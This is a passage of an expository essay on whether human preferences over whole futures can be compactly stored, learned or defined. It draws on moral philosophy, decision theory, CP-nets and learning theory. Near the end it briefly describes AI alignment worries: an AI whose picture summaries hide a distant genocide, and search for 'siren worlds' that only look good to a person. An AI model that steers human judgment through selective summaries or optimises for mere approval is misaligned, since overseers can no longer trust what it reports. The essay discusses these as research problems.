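Mikhail's programme starts from the assumption that moral cognition is modular and innate. He doesn't infer a separate moral faculty from the number of cases, although two rules that cover endless cases would be compact. He cites evidence from psychology, linguistics, anthropology and neuroscience. None of it is conclusive, but he thinks it gives the idea of an innate moral faculty "at least modest support".

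Joshua Greene and his colleagues attribute moral intuitions to emotional responses that humans inherited from their primate ancestors and to a general capacity for abstract reasoning. Their account does not require a special moral grammar, and it is compatible with the pigeonhole proof.

### Whether a code can capture good judgment

Some philosophers deny that good judgment follows a code. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) describes a kind person as someone with a reliable sensitivity, something like perception, to what a situation requires. She usually takes care not to hurt people's feelings, but she must also recognize when another person's right matters more than someone's being upset. According to McDowell, anyone who tried to reduce such an outlook to rules would eventually find that applying them mechanically seemed wrong. This could happen even if she had not changed her mind,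 because her view was not the kind of thing a universal formula could capture.

Jonathan Dancy holds a more radical version of this position, known as moral particularism. He argues that a consideration in favour of an action in one situation may count against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates this with the example of a funny remark. Its humour may be a reason to make it if the audience will enjoy it, and a stronger reason if the mood is too sombre, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive.

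Dancy's point is compatible with a very short rule. Suppose Ana gives a future one point for every wet day that follows a dry one, and subtracts one for every wet day that follows another wet day. Whether rain on the ninth day is good or bad depends on whether the eighth was wet, yet this one rule ranks all 140 trillion weather records. Generalists, who defend moral principles, make the same reply to Dancy. They say that reasons can change with context, but that the changes follow principles.

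McDowell's claim about formulas is harder to reconcile with the counting argument. If he means that no finite description could capture a person's judgments, he is wrong about any finite set of futures, because a complete description of her brain state would capture them. His claim might still be true of morality itself, which no brain has to store. But if right and wrong followed no pattern across the futures, nobody could judge them reliably. A person who had learned a million correct verdicts would still have to guess every new one, and her chance of getting a hundred new cases right would be one in 2^100.

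Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith make a similar argument in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn a word like "right" from a finite number of examples and then apply it to new cases. If right actions had nothing in common except that people call them right, the examples would not help with new cases, so there must be some pattern to learn.

The pattern may be intricate. In one example, someone learns that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. Then she learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and judges the action right. When she learns that it also caused many more deaths, she judges it wrong again.

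*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) offers a limited defence of the opposing view, that right actions have nothing in common in natural terms, meaning terms that don't already contain a moral judgment. The argument from learning leaves some room for this view, because it requires a pattern that humans can learn, and they might learn it with the help of emotions and concerns that a purely natural description leaves out.

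Both sides do accept that a complete list could, in principle, pair every possible situation with the right verdict, because they generally agree that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither side would count this list as a set of moral principles, because it would be full of irrelevant details and would explain nothing. Between such a list and a handful of principles, there could be patterns that are compact but too intricate for anyone to write down.

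A trained neural network could contain a pattern of this kind. Suppose engineers train a network with a million weights on some of Ana's moral verdicts, and it then agrees with her about new cases. The network would have the pattern Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe, since it has learned from a finite number of examples a megabyte of numbers that fixes every later verdict. Most of what McDowell says could also be true of the network. Perhaps no single weight corresponds to a principle, and every short rule anyone extracts from it has exceptions. He would have to give up only the strictest version of his claim, because the weights and the arithmetic amount to a formula, although nobody could use it to teach a child to be kind.

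The strongest version of particularism that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* considers defensible can accept even this without conceding anything. It holds that moral thought can be rational without a supply of principles, which are at best crutches that a sensitive person would not need. This is a claim about what a good judge relies on when she thinks, and it could be true regardless of how her neurons produce her judgments.

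McDowell takes a second argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who has been adding 2 reaches 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that she is still doing the same thing. Nothing she wrote before 1000 could have ruled this out. McDowell concludes that we should distrust the picture of understanding as a mechanism that reliably produces correct answers.

The pigeonhole proof doesn't depend on that picture, because it requires only that Ana's brain state determines what she writes next, whether that is 1002 or 1004. For the same reason, the proof doesn't separate her mistakes from her preferences. A brain state that makes her pick the wrong film by accident counts towards her ranking just as much as one that makes her pick the film she wants.

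### A procedure without a ranking

The generalists McKeever and Ridge argue that a wise person can judge the full range of new situations only if reasons and their exceptions are finite in number and work in regular ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics reply that wisdom doesn't have to extend that far, because a person's moral skill can be wide-ranging and still fail her in completely new circumstances.

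Ana's preferences might be incomplete in the same way. Some futures may be so strange that she could not rank them, however long she thought. In that case, there is no complete ranking for a procedure to generate.

Even a procedure that always gives an answer may fail to produce a ranking. Suppose Ana prefers the future with fewer wet days, unless the totals differ by only one, in which case she prefers the one with fewer wet weekend days. Three of her futures look like this:

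| Future | Wet days | Wet weekend days |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 11 | 3 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because in both cases the totals differ by one and she goes by the weekends. But she prefers A to C, because A has two fewer wet days. Her procedure fits in one sentence and settles all three comparisons, yet no order from best to worst agrees with them. So once we rule out the stored list, either Ana's compact procedure ranks all the futures or she has no complete ranking of them.

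## Forms a compact procedure can take, and how much evidence each needs

The simplest procedure for ranking a huge set of futures is to add up weights. Ana gives each feature a positive or negative weight, and a future's score is the sum of its features' weights. "Fewest wet days first" works this way, with a weight of minus one for every wet day. Other compact procedures set strict priorities, let the value of one feature depend on another, rank reasons instead of futures, or use no scores at all. Some of these take much more work than others each time they are used, and some would require far more of Ana's answers before anyone else could learn them.

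### Adding up weights

Suppose Ana cares about three facts about next weekend: whether her brother Luis visits, whether it stays dry, and whether she has cut her hay. There are eight possible weekends and 8! = 40,320 ways to rank them without ties. Only 96 of these rankings, or one in 420, can be produced by giving each fact a positive or negative weight and scoring each weekend by adding the weights of the facts that are true of it.

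To see why, suppose all three facts count in a weekend's favour, with Luis's visit worth the most and cut hay the least. This settles the bottom three and top three places. A weekend with none of the three comes last, then one with only the hay cut, then one that is only dry. The weekend with all three comes first, followed by the one that lacks only the cut hay and the one that lacks only dry weather. The order of the middle two is still open: one has only the visit, and the other is dry with the hay cut but no Luis. If Ana gives the visit 4 points, dry weather 3 and cut hay 2, the weekend without Luis ranks higher, by 5 points to 4. If she gives the visit 6 points instead, the weekend with Luis ranks higher.

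So each order of importance allows two rankings. There are 3! = 6 orders of importance, and each of the three facts can count for or against a weekend, which makes 2^3 = 8 combinations. Multiplying 6 by 8 by 2 gives 96.

Listing the divisors of whole numbers by size can produce the same two rankings. In the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) entry *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements*, David W. Wilson counts the ways to order the divisors of a product of different primes. With three primes, only two orders are possible, depending on whether the largest prime comes before or after the product of the other two. The divisors of 30 are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 and 30, so 5 comes before 2 × 3. The divisors of 42 are 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 14, 21 and 42, so 7 comes after 2 × 3.

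Ana could choose her weights in infinitely many ways, but most changes, such as raising the visit from 6 points to 7, leave the ranking the same. In *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, Maclagan treats each set of weights as a point in space. Every comparison between two futures divides that space in two, and all the points in one region give the same ranking, so she counts the regions to find the number of additive rankings. With seven features there are about 138 trillion, so 47 bits can record any one of them. An arbitrary ranking of the same 128 futures takes 717 bits.

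For 47 features, an upper bound on the number of additive rankings is enough. *The Enumeration of Comparative Probability Relations* (Fine and Gill, 1976) studies rankings of events by probability, which follow the same arithmetic, and gives an upper bound of the order of 3^(n^2). The 3 appears because, when Ana compares two futures, each weight counts for one of them, for the other, or for neither if both futures have the feature or both lack it. For n = 47 the bound gives about 3,500 bits, while an arbitrary ranking takes 6.4 × 10^15 bits. At 10 bits a second, Ana could learn an additive ranking of all 140 trillion futures in about six minutes.

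An additive ranking can't express everything Ana might want. She wants rain while the hay is growing, but dry weather once she has cut it, so that it doesn't rot. An additive ranking gives dry weather only one weight, which can't be positive in one case and negative in the other.

She could repair the procedure by giving extra points to pairs of features, such as dry weather together with cut hay. The 47 features form 1,081 pairs, so she would have 1,128 weights in all. Counting regions as before shows that storing a ranking of this kind takes at most about 105,000 bits, or 13 kilobytes. She could also give points to triples and larger groups, but giving every possible combination its own weight would take 140 trillion weights, making the procedure about as long as the original list.

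Preferences can also fail to be additive in a less obvious way. Number five features from 1 to 5, and suppose Ana prefers:

- 1 and 2 together to 4 alone
- 1 and 4 to 2 and 3
- 2 and 4 to 1 and 5
- 3 and 5 to 1, 2 and 4

Her four preferences cannot come from adding weights. The preferred futures would need a higher combined total than the rejected ones, but both groups contain features 1, 2 and 4 twice and features 3 and 5 once, so their totals are equal. Maclagan gives a complete ranking of all 32 futures that contains these four preferences. In this ranking, adding the same new feature to two futures never reverses their order, so no feature switches from good to bad as hay weather does. With four features or fewer, every ranking that meets this condition is additive. With seven features, about 62% of the rankings that meet it are not additive.

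### Strict priorities and rules in words

Ana might follow a *lexicographic* rule, under which she never trades one feature off against another. It works like alphabetical order, where the first letter that differs determines which word comes first. If Luis's visit matters most to her, she prefers any weekend with him to any weekend without him, and considers the weather only when he visits on both weekends or on neither.

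Any lexicographic ranking is also additive, because weights that double with each step up in priority, such as 1, 2 and 4 for three features, produce the same order. Of the 96 additive rankings of Ana's weekends, exactly half are lexicographic. For 47 features, a lexicographic ranking takes only about 245 bits to store: 198 for the order of priority and 47 for whether each feature is good or bad. It is also quick to use, because Ana would have to look at only two features on average to find a difference between two futures picked at random.

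The drawback is that no gain on a lower priority can make up for a loss on a higher one. If Ana gives priority to the first of her 47 days, she prefers a dry first day followed by 46 days of rain to a wet first day followed by 46 dry ones. Few people would endorse that, although some might rank a promise or a child's safety above everything else in this way.

Lexicographic rules are easy to put into words. The economist Ariel Rubinstein suggests that because people often deliberate in words, the words available to them may restrict the preferences they can have. In *Definable preferences*, he calls a preference definable in a language if some formula in that language is true of exactly the pairs in which the first option is preferred to the second. He thinks economists should ask whether the preferences in their models are definable.

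How strict the requirement is depends on the language. If Ana can mention every feature of both futures and combine these facts with "and", "or" and "not", she can define any ranking by writing out all the pairs, but her formula may be as long as the list. The requirement becomes strict if the formula has to be short or the language is less expressive.

Suppose Ana is choosing between towns and can say only which town is better by each of several criteria, such as climate, rent and distance from Luis. She may say "prefer the town that wins on most criteria", but this can go in a circle:

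| Town | Climate | Rent | Distance from Luis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | worst | best | middle |
| C | middle | worst | best |

B beats A on rent and distance, C beats B on climate and distance, and A beats C on climate and rent. Rubinstein proved that a formula in this language can guarantee a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the towns are like, only if it is lexicographic. Economists usually leave lexicographic preferences out of their models.

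Ana can compare two futures with a formula by working through it once, so the time she needs grows with the formula's length. A short formula gives a quick answer as long as she can tell whether each fact in it is true.

### Preferences that depend on other features

Ana's wishes about the hay are easy to state as rules:

- She prefers a weekend with Luis to one without him.
- She prefers the hay cut to uncut.
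- If the hay is cut, she prefers dry weather, and if not, she prefers rain.

Each rule applies when everything else is equal. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) represents such rules as a conditional preference network, or CP-net. Each feature has a table of preferences, and arrows show which other features the table depends on. Ana's network has a single arrow, from hay to weather.

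Each rule compares weekends that differ in one feature, but the rules can be chained. Rain would improve a dry weekend with uncut hay and no Luis, since the hay is still growing. Cutting the hay would improve it again, and so would a change to dry weather and then a visit from Luis. Ana prefers the weekend at the end of any such chain to the one at the start.

Eight weekends make 28 pairs to compare, and these rules settle 22 of them. They don't settle, for example, whether Ana would give up Luis's visit to get the hay cut in dry weather. Of the 40,320 complete rankings, 14 agree with all her rules, and none of those 14 is additive.

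The size of a network depends on how many other features each table involves. Sloane (2014), in *Number of conditional preference networks (or CP nets) on n nodes*, lists 488 networks for three features and about 5 × 10^41 for seven, so recording a seven-feature network takes 139 bits, three times as many as an additive ranking. If one of 47 features depended on all the others, its table would have 70 trillion rows. But if each feature depends on at most three others, no table needs more than eight rows, and the whole network fits into about 1,200 bits.

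If no feature in this small network depends on itself through a circle of other features, Ana can find the best future quickly. She first settles the features that depend on no others, then chooses the rest to suit. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that this takes time proportional to the size of the network. Comparing two given futures may take a very long time, even though the network is small. This task is NP-hard even in networks without circles, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general.

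Two preferences can also reasonably depend on each other, forming a circle. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) describes a diner who prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, and who also prefers red wine if the food is meat and white if it is fish. No network without circles gives the same preferences.

Goldsmith and colleagues prove that comparing two futures in a general network is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given enough time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast method for one would give fast methods for all the others. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

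The proof relies on a resemblance between preference networks and planning problems. In a standard planning problem, a robot has to get from one state of the world to another, and each action is possible only under certain conditions. Improvements in a preference network are also possible only under certain conditions, and a chain of improvements corresponds to a plan. Like a plan, a chain may have to undo and repeat the same step many times. In some networks, the length of even the shortest chain between two futures grows exponentially with the number of features.

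The theorem concerns how the work grows as networks get larger, so it doesn't determine how long a particular network with 47 features would take. But even a small network can be too slow to use, like the rule of perfect play in chess. If Ana answers within seconds, she can't be searching through exponentially long chains. She must be using a shortcut, and her answers follow it even where it disagrees with the network.

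Circular dependencies can also lead to contradiction. Suppose Ana wants the village fair to take place only if Luis is visiting. She also wants Luis to stay away if there is a fair, because he spends too much, and to come if there isn't one. She then prefers the fair without Luis to the fair with him, neither to the fair alone, Luis alone to neither, and Luis with the fair to Luis alone. Each rule is reasonable, but together they imply that she prefers having Luis and the fair to having Luis and the fair. Goldsmith and colleagues show that checking a general network for such loops is also PSPACE-complete, so if Ana had many rules, they could contradict each other and she would have no practical way to find out.

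### Ranking reasons instead of futures

Ana may care about only a few results of the 47 days of weather, such as whether the hay dries, the well fills and Luis's journey is safe. She can then rank the eight combinations of these three results and rank each weather record by the combination it produces. Storing the ranking of combinations takes 16 bits. It gives all 140 trillion records a place, though most are tied with trillions of others.

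*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) develops a theory of this kind, in which a person's preferences follow from the reasons that motivate her and a "weighing relation" that compares combinations of reasons. The weighing relation doesn't have to be additive. Ana could care about a full well only if the hay has failed, or treat two small worries as worse than one large one.

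However, an arbitrary ranking of combinations of reasons grows just as fast as an arbitrary ranking of futures. Ten reasons have 1,024 combinations, and storing an arbitrary ranking of them takes 8,769 bits. With 47 reasons, an arbitrary weighing relation would already be too large for a brain to store, even on the most generous estimate of its capacity. So a reason-based procedure is compact only if the reasons are few or the weighing relation follows a pattern.

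Ana also needs a way to tell which reasons apply to a future. Counting the dry days after haymaking may be easy, but whether Luis has a safe journey depends on roads, rivers and his driving. Most of the description length and work may go into recognizing the reasons rather than weighing them.

*Where do preferences come from?* (2013), by the same two authors, bases a person's preferences on whichever properties of the options are motivationally salient, meaning that they move the person. Those preferences can change when new properties become salient. If a neighbour mentions that the river has flooded in the past, Ana may start to care about heavy rain upstream. Her ranking of weather records then changes, although she may still compare any given combinations of reasons as she did before.

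### Completing a pattern

All these procedures contain something that looks like a value, such as a weight, a priority or a preference between reasons. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model of human decisions that has no value scale. It treats people as if each had a large language model in the brain, a program that has learned from a great deal of text which words are likely to come next. In the basic operation, called predictive pattern completion, the brain samples a likely next symbol given the earlier ones.

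On this account, when Ana chooses between two films of her future life, her choice continues a sequence made up of her memories, the situation and the two descriptions. She doesn't score either film. If most of what she remembers about herself concerns quiet evenings at home, she will probably pick the quieter film. Leibo and colleagues think we should judge a theory by its usefulness, and they don't claim that this one describes how people really are. They use it to explain why the behaviour people consider appropriate depends so much on context.

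Pattern completion can produce any of the rankings above, if the patterns Ana has learned happen to fit them. It can also produce choices that fit no ranking. Because it samples, it may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Its size is that of the stored patterns, which could be anything up to the capacity of Ana's brain. Answering takes fairly little computation, because her brain has to process the two descriptions and produce a continuation, without considering any other futures.

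The forms compare as follows for 47 features. The reason-based entry assumes ten reasons.

| Form | What it can express | Size | Work for one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | Strict priorities without trade-offs | 245 bits | Check features until two differ |
| Additive | Trade-offs between features with fixed values | At most about 3,500 bits | Two sums |
| Additive with pairs | Also lets two features affect each other's value | At most about 105,000 bits | Two longer sums |
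| Conditional network, three dependencies per feature | Values that depend on other features, with many pairs left open | About 1,200 bits | Possibly an enormous search |
| Reason-based (Dietrich and List) | Any trade-off between reasons, with ties elsewhere | 8,769 bits, plus a way to recognize the reasons | Recognize the reasons, then look up the combination |
| Definable (Rubinstein) | Whatever the language allows | The length of the formula | Work through the formula once |
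| Pattern completion (Leibo and colleagues) | Any pattern of choices, including inconsistent ones | Up to the capacity of the brain | Process the descriptions and continue |

### Learning a ranking from chosen questions

Each time Ana compares two futures, her answer gives at most one bit of information about her ranking. Learning an arbitrary ranking of N futures this way therefore takes at least log2(N!) comparisons, so eight weekends require at least 16. With 47 features, Ana would need 200 million years at one answer a second.

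If the questioner knows that Ana adds weights, seven questions are enough to rank the eight weekends. Three establish whether each fact counts for or against a weekend. Up to three more sort the facts by importance, and the last establishes which of the two middle weekends ranks higher. Six questions cannot guarantee the full ranking, because six answers can distinguish only 64 rankings and 96 are possible.

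*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) extends this idea to items with positions in a d-dimensional space. It assumes that the person has an ideal point in that space and prefers whatever lies closer to it. Similarly, an optician can find a good prescription among millions by asking "better or worse?" a few times, presumably because he understands how prescriptions relate to one another.

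Each comparison shows which side of a boundary the ideal point is on. Jamieson and Nowak's method takes the items in random order and asks about a pair only if the earlier answers don't already determine the result. As the region that could contain the ideal point shrinks, fewer new boundaries cross it, so the method can infer most of the remaining comparisons without asking. There are about N^(2d) possible rankings of this kind, far fewer than N!, and the average number of questions is at most a constant times d × log2 N.

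In three dimensions, the minimum for ranking 140 trillion futures is only about 280 questions. In Jamieson and Nowak's simulations with 100 items, their method never asked more than twice the minimum. The method reduces the number of questions but not the amount of computing, because it still has to place every item in the ranking.

The result depends on several assumptions. The questioner must already know where every item lies in the space, every answer must fit the ranking, and all the possible rankings must be about equally likely. Without the last assumption, an unlucky arrangement in two or more dimensions can require at least N − 1 questions. The questioner must also choose each question based on earlier answers. If the questions are random, recovering the exact ranking requires comparing nearly all the pairs.

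Real judgments are less tidy. Jamieson and Nowak tested an error-tolerant version on people's ratings of how similar 100 sounds were, ranking the sounds by their similarity to each one in turn. With the sounds placed on a two-dimensional map, the method used about 15% of the possible comparisons and got 31% of the pairs wrong. This was only somewhat worse than the map itself, which failed to match people's judgments on 23% of the pairs. Adding a third dimension lowered the error rates only slightly, to 29% for the method and 21% for the map.

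### Learning from random questions

A questioner often can't choose the comparisons and must use whatever choices come up. A theorem about learning gives a number of answers that is enough in this case, if the ranking only has to be right about most pairs.

Suppose the learner knows that Ana's ranking is one of 2^k candidates, so that k bits are enough to specify it. The learner sees her answers to m randomly drawn comparisons and picks any candidate that agrees with all of them. Call a candidate bad if it would get more than 1% of such comparisons wrong. The chance that a particular bad candidate agrees with all m answers is at most 0.99^m, which is less than e^(−0.01m). There are at most 2^k bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is less than 2^k × e^(−0.01m). To bring this down to 1%, the learner needs:

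m = (k × 0.693 + 4.6) / 0.01

Here 0.693 and 4.6 are the natural logarithms of 2 and 100. For an additive ranking of 47 features, k is 3,500 and m is about 243,000.

Anselm Blumer and colleagues used this calculation in *Occam's razor* (1987) to show that a learner can make reliable predictions whenever it has an efficient way of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits its observations. Because there are few short hypotheses, a bad one is unlikely to fit many observations by luck, whether or not the world is simple.

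The table applies the formula to classes of different sizes, always for at most 1% error with 99% confidence.

| What the learner knows about the ranking | Bits | Comparisons that suffice | Time at one a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is lexicographic, with 47 features | 245 | 17,400 | 5 hours |
| It is additive, with 47 features | 3,500 | 243,000 | 3 days |
| A network with a million 8-bit weights produces it | 8 × 10^6 | 5.5 × 10^8 | 18 years |
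| It fits into learned memory (Landauer) | 10^9 | 7 × 10^10 | 2,200 years |
| It fits into 10^15 synapses | 4.7 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^17 | 10 billion years |

So the fact that Ana's ranking fits in her brain gives no useful guarantee that anyone could learn it from her choices. These numbers of answers are sufficient, but a learner may need far fewer if the class has a helpful structure. Some classes that would fit in a brain do need about that many. Suppose Ana carries an arbitrary acceptable-or-not mark for every future with 52 features, which takes 4.5 × 10^15 bits. Seeing some of the marks doesn't help a learner predict the others. If it guesses the marks it hasn't seen and gets half of them right, it must still see 98% of all the marks to get its error down to 1%.

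What the learner already knows can greatly reduce the evidence it needs. The formula uses the number of candidates that remain possible, not the number of bits in Ana's brain. Ana shares most of what goes into her judgments with many other people, including her grasp of language and weather and her knowledge that wet hay rots. A learner that already has this knowledge needs evidence only about what sets Ana apart. If 3,500 bits are enough to specify that difference, 243,000 comparisons are again enough, however large the complete procedure is.

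The formula also doesn't include the computing needed to find a candidate that fits the answers. This is manageable for additive rankings, because each answer is an inequality between sums of weights, and standard methods can solve many of these inequalities at once. It could be very hard for general preference networks, because even checking whether a network agrees with one answer may take an enormous search.

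Conversely, if a class of hypotheses can be learned efficiently, it can be learned by finding compact hypotheses, provided that adding a list of exceptions to any hypothesis in the class gives another member of the class. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) proves this, strengthening an earlier theorem by Board and Pitt.

*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* stresses that these results hold only when the observations contain no errors and each is an independent draw from the same source. If Ana sometimes presses the wrong button, there may be no candidate that fits all her answers. The learner can then estimate how often each candidate disagrees with her and choose the one that disagrees least often. About 12 million answers, 50 times as many as before, are enough to estimate this rate to within one percentage point for every additive ranking, with 99%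 confidence.

Drawing questions from the same source matters just as much, because the 1% error is an average over questions like those the learner has seen. If fewer than one question in a hundred involves a long drought, a learner can get every drought question wrong and still meet the target. If the questions change, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a learner questions Ana only in late summer, after she has cut her hay. A single positive weight for dry weather fits every answer she gives, and more late-summer answers will only confirm it. In spring, when the hay is still growing and she is hoping for rain, the learner will predict that she wants dry weather.

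## What a preference between whole futures can be

Ana can hear a complete 47-day weather record in under a minute, but she could never take in a complete future. A film of her own life that included everything she would notice would run as long as her life, and a complete future also contains everyone else's lives. So even with unlimited storage, Ana could compare futures only through summaries, which leave almost everything out. If she can never examine future A or future B in full, it is unclear what it means for her to prefer A to B.

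### What Ana would say

Russell concedes nobody could carry out his comparison of two films, but he expects a clear preference would in many cases emerge long before the viewer had seen every detail. Ana might be unable to predict her choice, even from a plot summary, yet he thinks the question has an answer "based on who you are now". He compares this to durian, a fruit that some people rank above all others and some liken to sewage. When he wrote the book, Russell had avoided tasting it, so he didn't know which group he belonged to, but there was already a fact about how he would react.

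This is a *dispositional* account of preference. A glass is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. In the same way, Ana prefers A to B if, starting from the way she is now, she would choose A after seeing both under suitable conditions.

On this account, Ana's everyday choices are only indirect evidence of her preferences. Russell imagines a careers adviser who asks a school-leaver to choose between "librarian" and "coal miner". The school-leaver doesn't know how she would feel about coal dust, how she would make the best of either job, or how long the local mine will stay open, so her answer is only a hint about which life she would prefer.

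How soon Ana can tell which future she prefers depends on her procedure. If she compares features in strict order of priority, a few are usually enough. If she counts wet days, she can be sure only when one future's lead is larger than the number of days left. For two typical records, that happens in the last few days.

The comparison with durian also has a weak point, because two lifetimes of film would change Ana, whereas a bite of fruit leaves her much as she was. A mind that could absorb both films in an afternoon would not be hers. Russell suggests that she could experience them "in a compressed form", but then somebody has to decide what to leave out.

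### Two summaries of the same futures

In future A, Ana sells the family farm and moves close to Luis. In future B, she keeps the farm and lives far from him. One questioner tells her only that she lives near Luis in A and far from him in B, and she chooses A. Another tells her only that she sells the farm in A and keeps it in B, and she chooses B. Both summaries accurately describe the same two futures.

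Whoever sets the conditions for a comparison can often determine the answer. When each of two futures has some advantage over the other, a summary can favor one by mentioning only its advantages, even if no one intends to deceive. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. Unless the AI already considers this important enough to point out, he will probably miss it and rank that world about as high as one without the genocide. To choose a fair summary, the AI would already need to know much of what it is trying to learn about his preferences.

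The problem gets worse if a machine searches for the future that Ana would rate highest. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a follow-up essay, warns of "siren worlds", which look good to people without being good. Even a perfect model of Ana's reactions would not prevent this, because the machine would be searching for whatever she reacts to favourably.

Ana could choose her own questions instead. That would give her some protection against a biased summary, but she wouldn't know to ask about a genocide she had no reason to suspect. She could also require that her answer be stable, so that no further true detail would reverse it. If the futures have only 47 features, her answer will be stable by the time she knows all 47. With a real future, she might never reach that point, or might reach it without knowing. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*,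 a reader's commentary on Russell's book, observes that even the most powerful computer would have to simplify future lives before choosing among them, and asks where it should start simplifying.

So the dispositional account is incomplete until somebody specifies the conditions, and different conditions can give Ana different rankings. Several theorists avoid the problem by starting from something smaller than a complete future.

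### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage faced this difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, a person chooses among acts, and each act has a consequence for every possible state of the world. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* describes this as part of the orthodox view, which treats preferences among acts with uncertain outcomes as the fundamental concept of decision theory. Taken literally, Savage's theory would have Ana choose once, now, among complete plans for the rest of her life. Savage thought this was far beyond anyone's ability, and that people instead deal with *small worlds*, which ignore most of the distinctions in the *grand world*.

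An example in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) has this form, although the paper uses it for another purpose. A shop employee can refund a customer, refuse, or ask to inspect the product first. The possible states cover the price, whether the product works and whether the customer is telling the truth. The outcomes record the money involved and whether the decision fits the shop's return policy. This small world ends with the refund, but in the grand world the customer may come back for another twenty years or complain to all her friends, so each outcome of the small world still leaves a great deal uncertain.

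Savage could not fully explain how preferences in a small world relate to those in the grand world. Suppose Ana thinks Saturday is equally likely to be wet or dry, and a visit from Luis is worth twice as much to her on a dry day. She therefore prefers a visit only if it is dry to a visit only if it is wet. In a small world where "Luis visits" has one fixed value, all her choices could satisfy Savage's conditions and still imply that she gives dry weather a probability of two thirds, when she actually gives it one half. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in this way, but admitted that he had no workable test to rule it out.

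### Preferences among propositions

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the need for complete worlds by defining preferences over propositions, such as "Luis lives nearby". A proposition is often understood as the set of all worlds in which it is true. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of the Eiffel Tower being in Rome, which is true in many possible worlds that differ in other ways.

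In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. This explains Ana's two answers about Luis and the farm. Suppose that when she thinks about her future, she considers ten equally likely possibilities:

| | Ana keeps the farm | Ana sells the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Lives near Luis | 2 possibilities, worth 10 each | 2 possibilities, worth 4 each |
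| Lives far from Luis | 5 possibilities, worth 6 each | 1 possibility, worth 0 |

Living near Luis has an average value of 7, compared with 5 for living far away, so the first questioner hears that Ana prefers A. Keeping the farm averages about 7.1 and selling it about 2.7, so the second hears that she prefers B. Once Ana knows both facts, A is worth 4 and B is worth 6, and she chooses B. All three answers come from the same table. She hasn't contradicted herself, because the first two answers express different propositions.

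Real people may also reverse their answers for worse reasons, as experiments in the next section suggest. But a reversal alone doesn't prove that Ana lacks consistent preferences.

Starting from propositions can also make a ranking small enough to store. It doesn't help if Ana has preferences among all propositions about the weather, because each of the 140 trillion weather records is itself a proposition, and she still has to rank them all. But she may have preferences only among short summaries. About 134,000 different summaries give the weather on at most three of the 47 days. Storing an arbitrary ranking of them takes 2.1 million bits, a small fraction of even Landauer's estimate of what people remember. At 10 bits a second, Ana could learn it in two and a half days. If the summaries can mention up to five days, the ranking takes 1.3 billion bits, slightly more than Landauer's estimate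 but far below the estimates based on synapses. The counting argument therefore can't rule out a stored list of preferences among short summaries.

### Demski's case against complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski uses a version of Jeffrey's theory based on the mathematician Ethan Bolker's axioms to criticize a view he calls reductive utility. On that view, a utility function assigns values to worlds, which are complete physical configurations of the universe, and a program can compute each value to any desired precision.

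One of Demski's objections is that people care about things like beauty and consciousness, so a utility function that takes in a list of particles also has to compute where these are present. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory treats tables and chairs the same way as quarks, because a person can have beliefs about all of them. It doesn't require complete worlds to exist, because its axioms assume that any event, however detailed, can be described in more detail.

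His other objection concerns endless futures. Suppose you gain 10 points if you ever press a certain button and lose 10 if you never do. A program that checks the days one by one will find the first press if there is one, but will search forever if there is none, so no program can compute the value of every such future. But you can assign a probability p to the proposition that you will ever press the button, value your prospects at 20p − 10, and lower p as days pass without a press. None of this requires inspecting an infinite future.

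Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have "expectations on propositions". A reviewer of the essay considers the case weak. The reviewer agrees that describing worlds in physical terms causes a problem, but complains that Demski doesn't explain how to construct the propositions or how an agent should revise the propositions' values. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs preferences that no program can compute. Ana's 47-day records don't raise that difficulty, because a program can read each one to the end.

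### The things Ana cares about

Wentworth agrees with Demski that people don't value arrangements of particles, but argues that they care about the actual world and not just their beliefs about it. Ana wants Luis to be safe, and if he had drowned, a convincing letter saying he was safe would not give her what she wants. According to Wentworth, human values depend on *latent variables*, which are things in a person's model of the world that she can't observe directly. One example is another person's happiness, which she has to infer from signs such as a smile.

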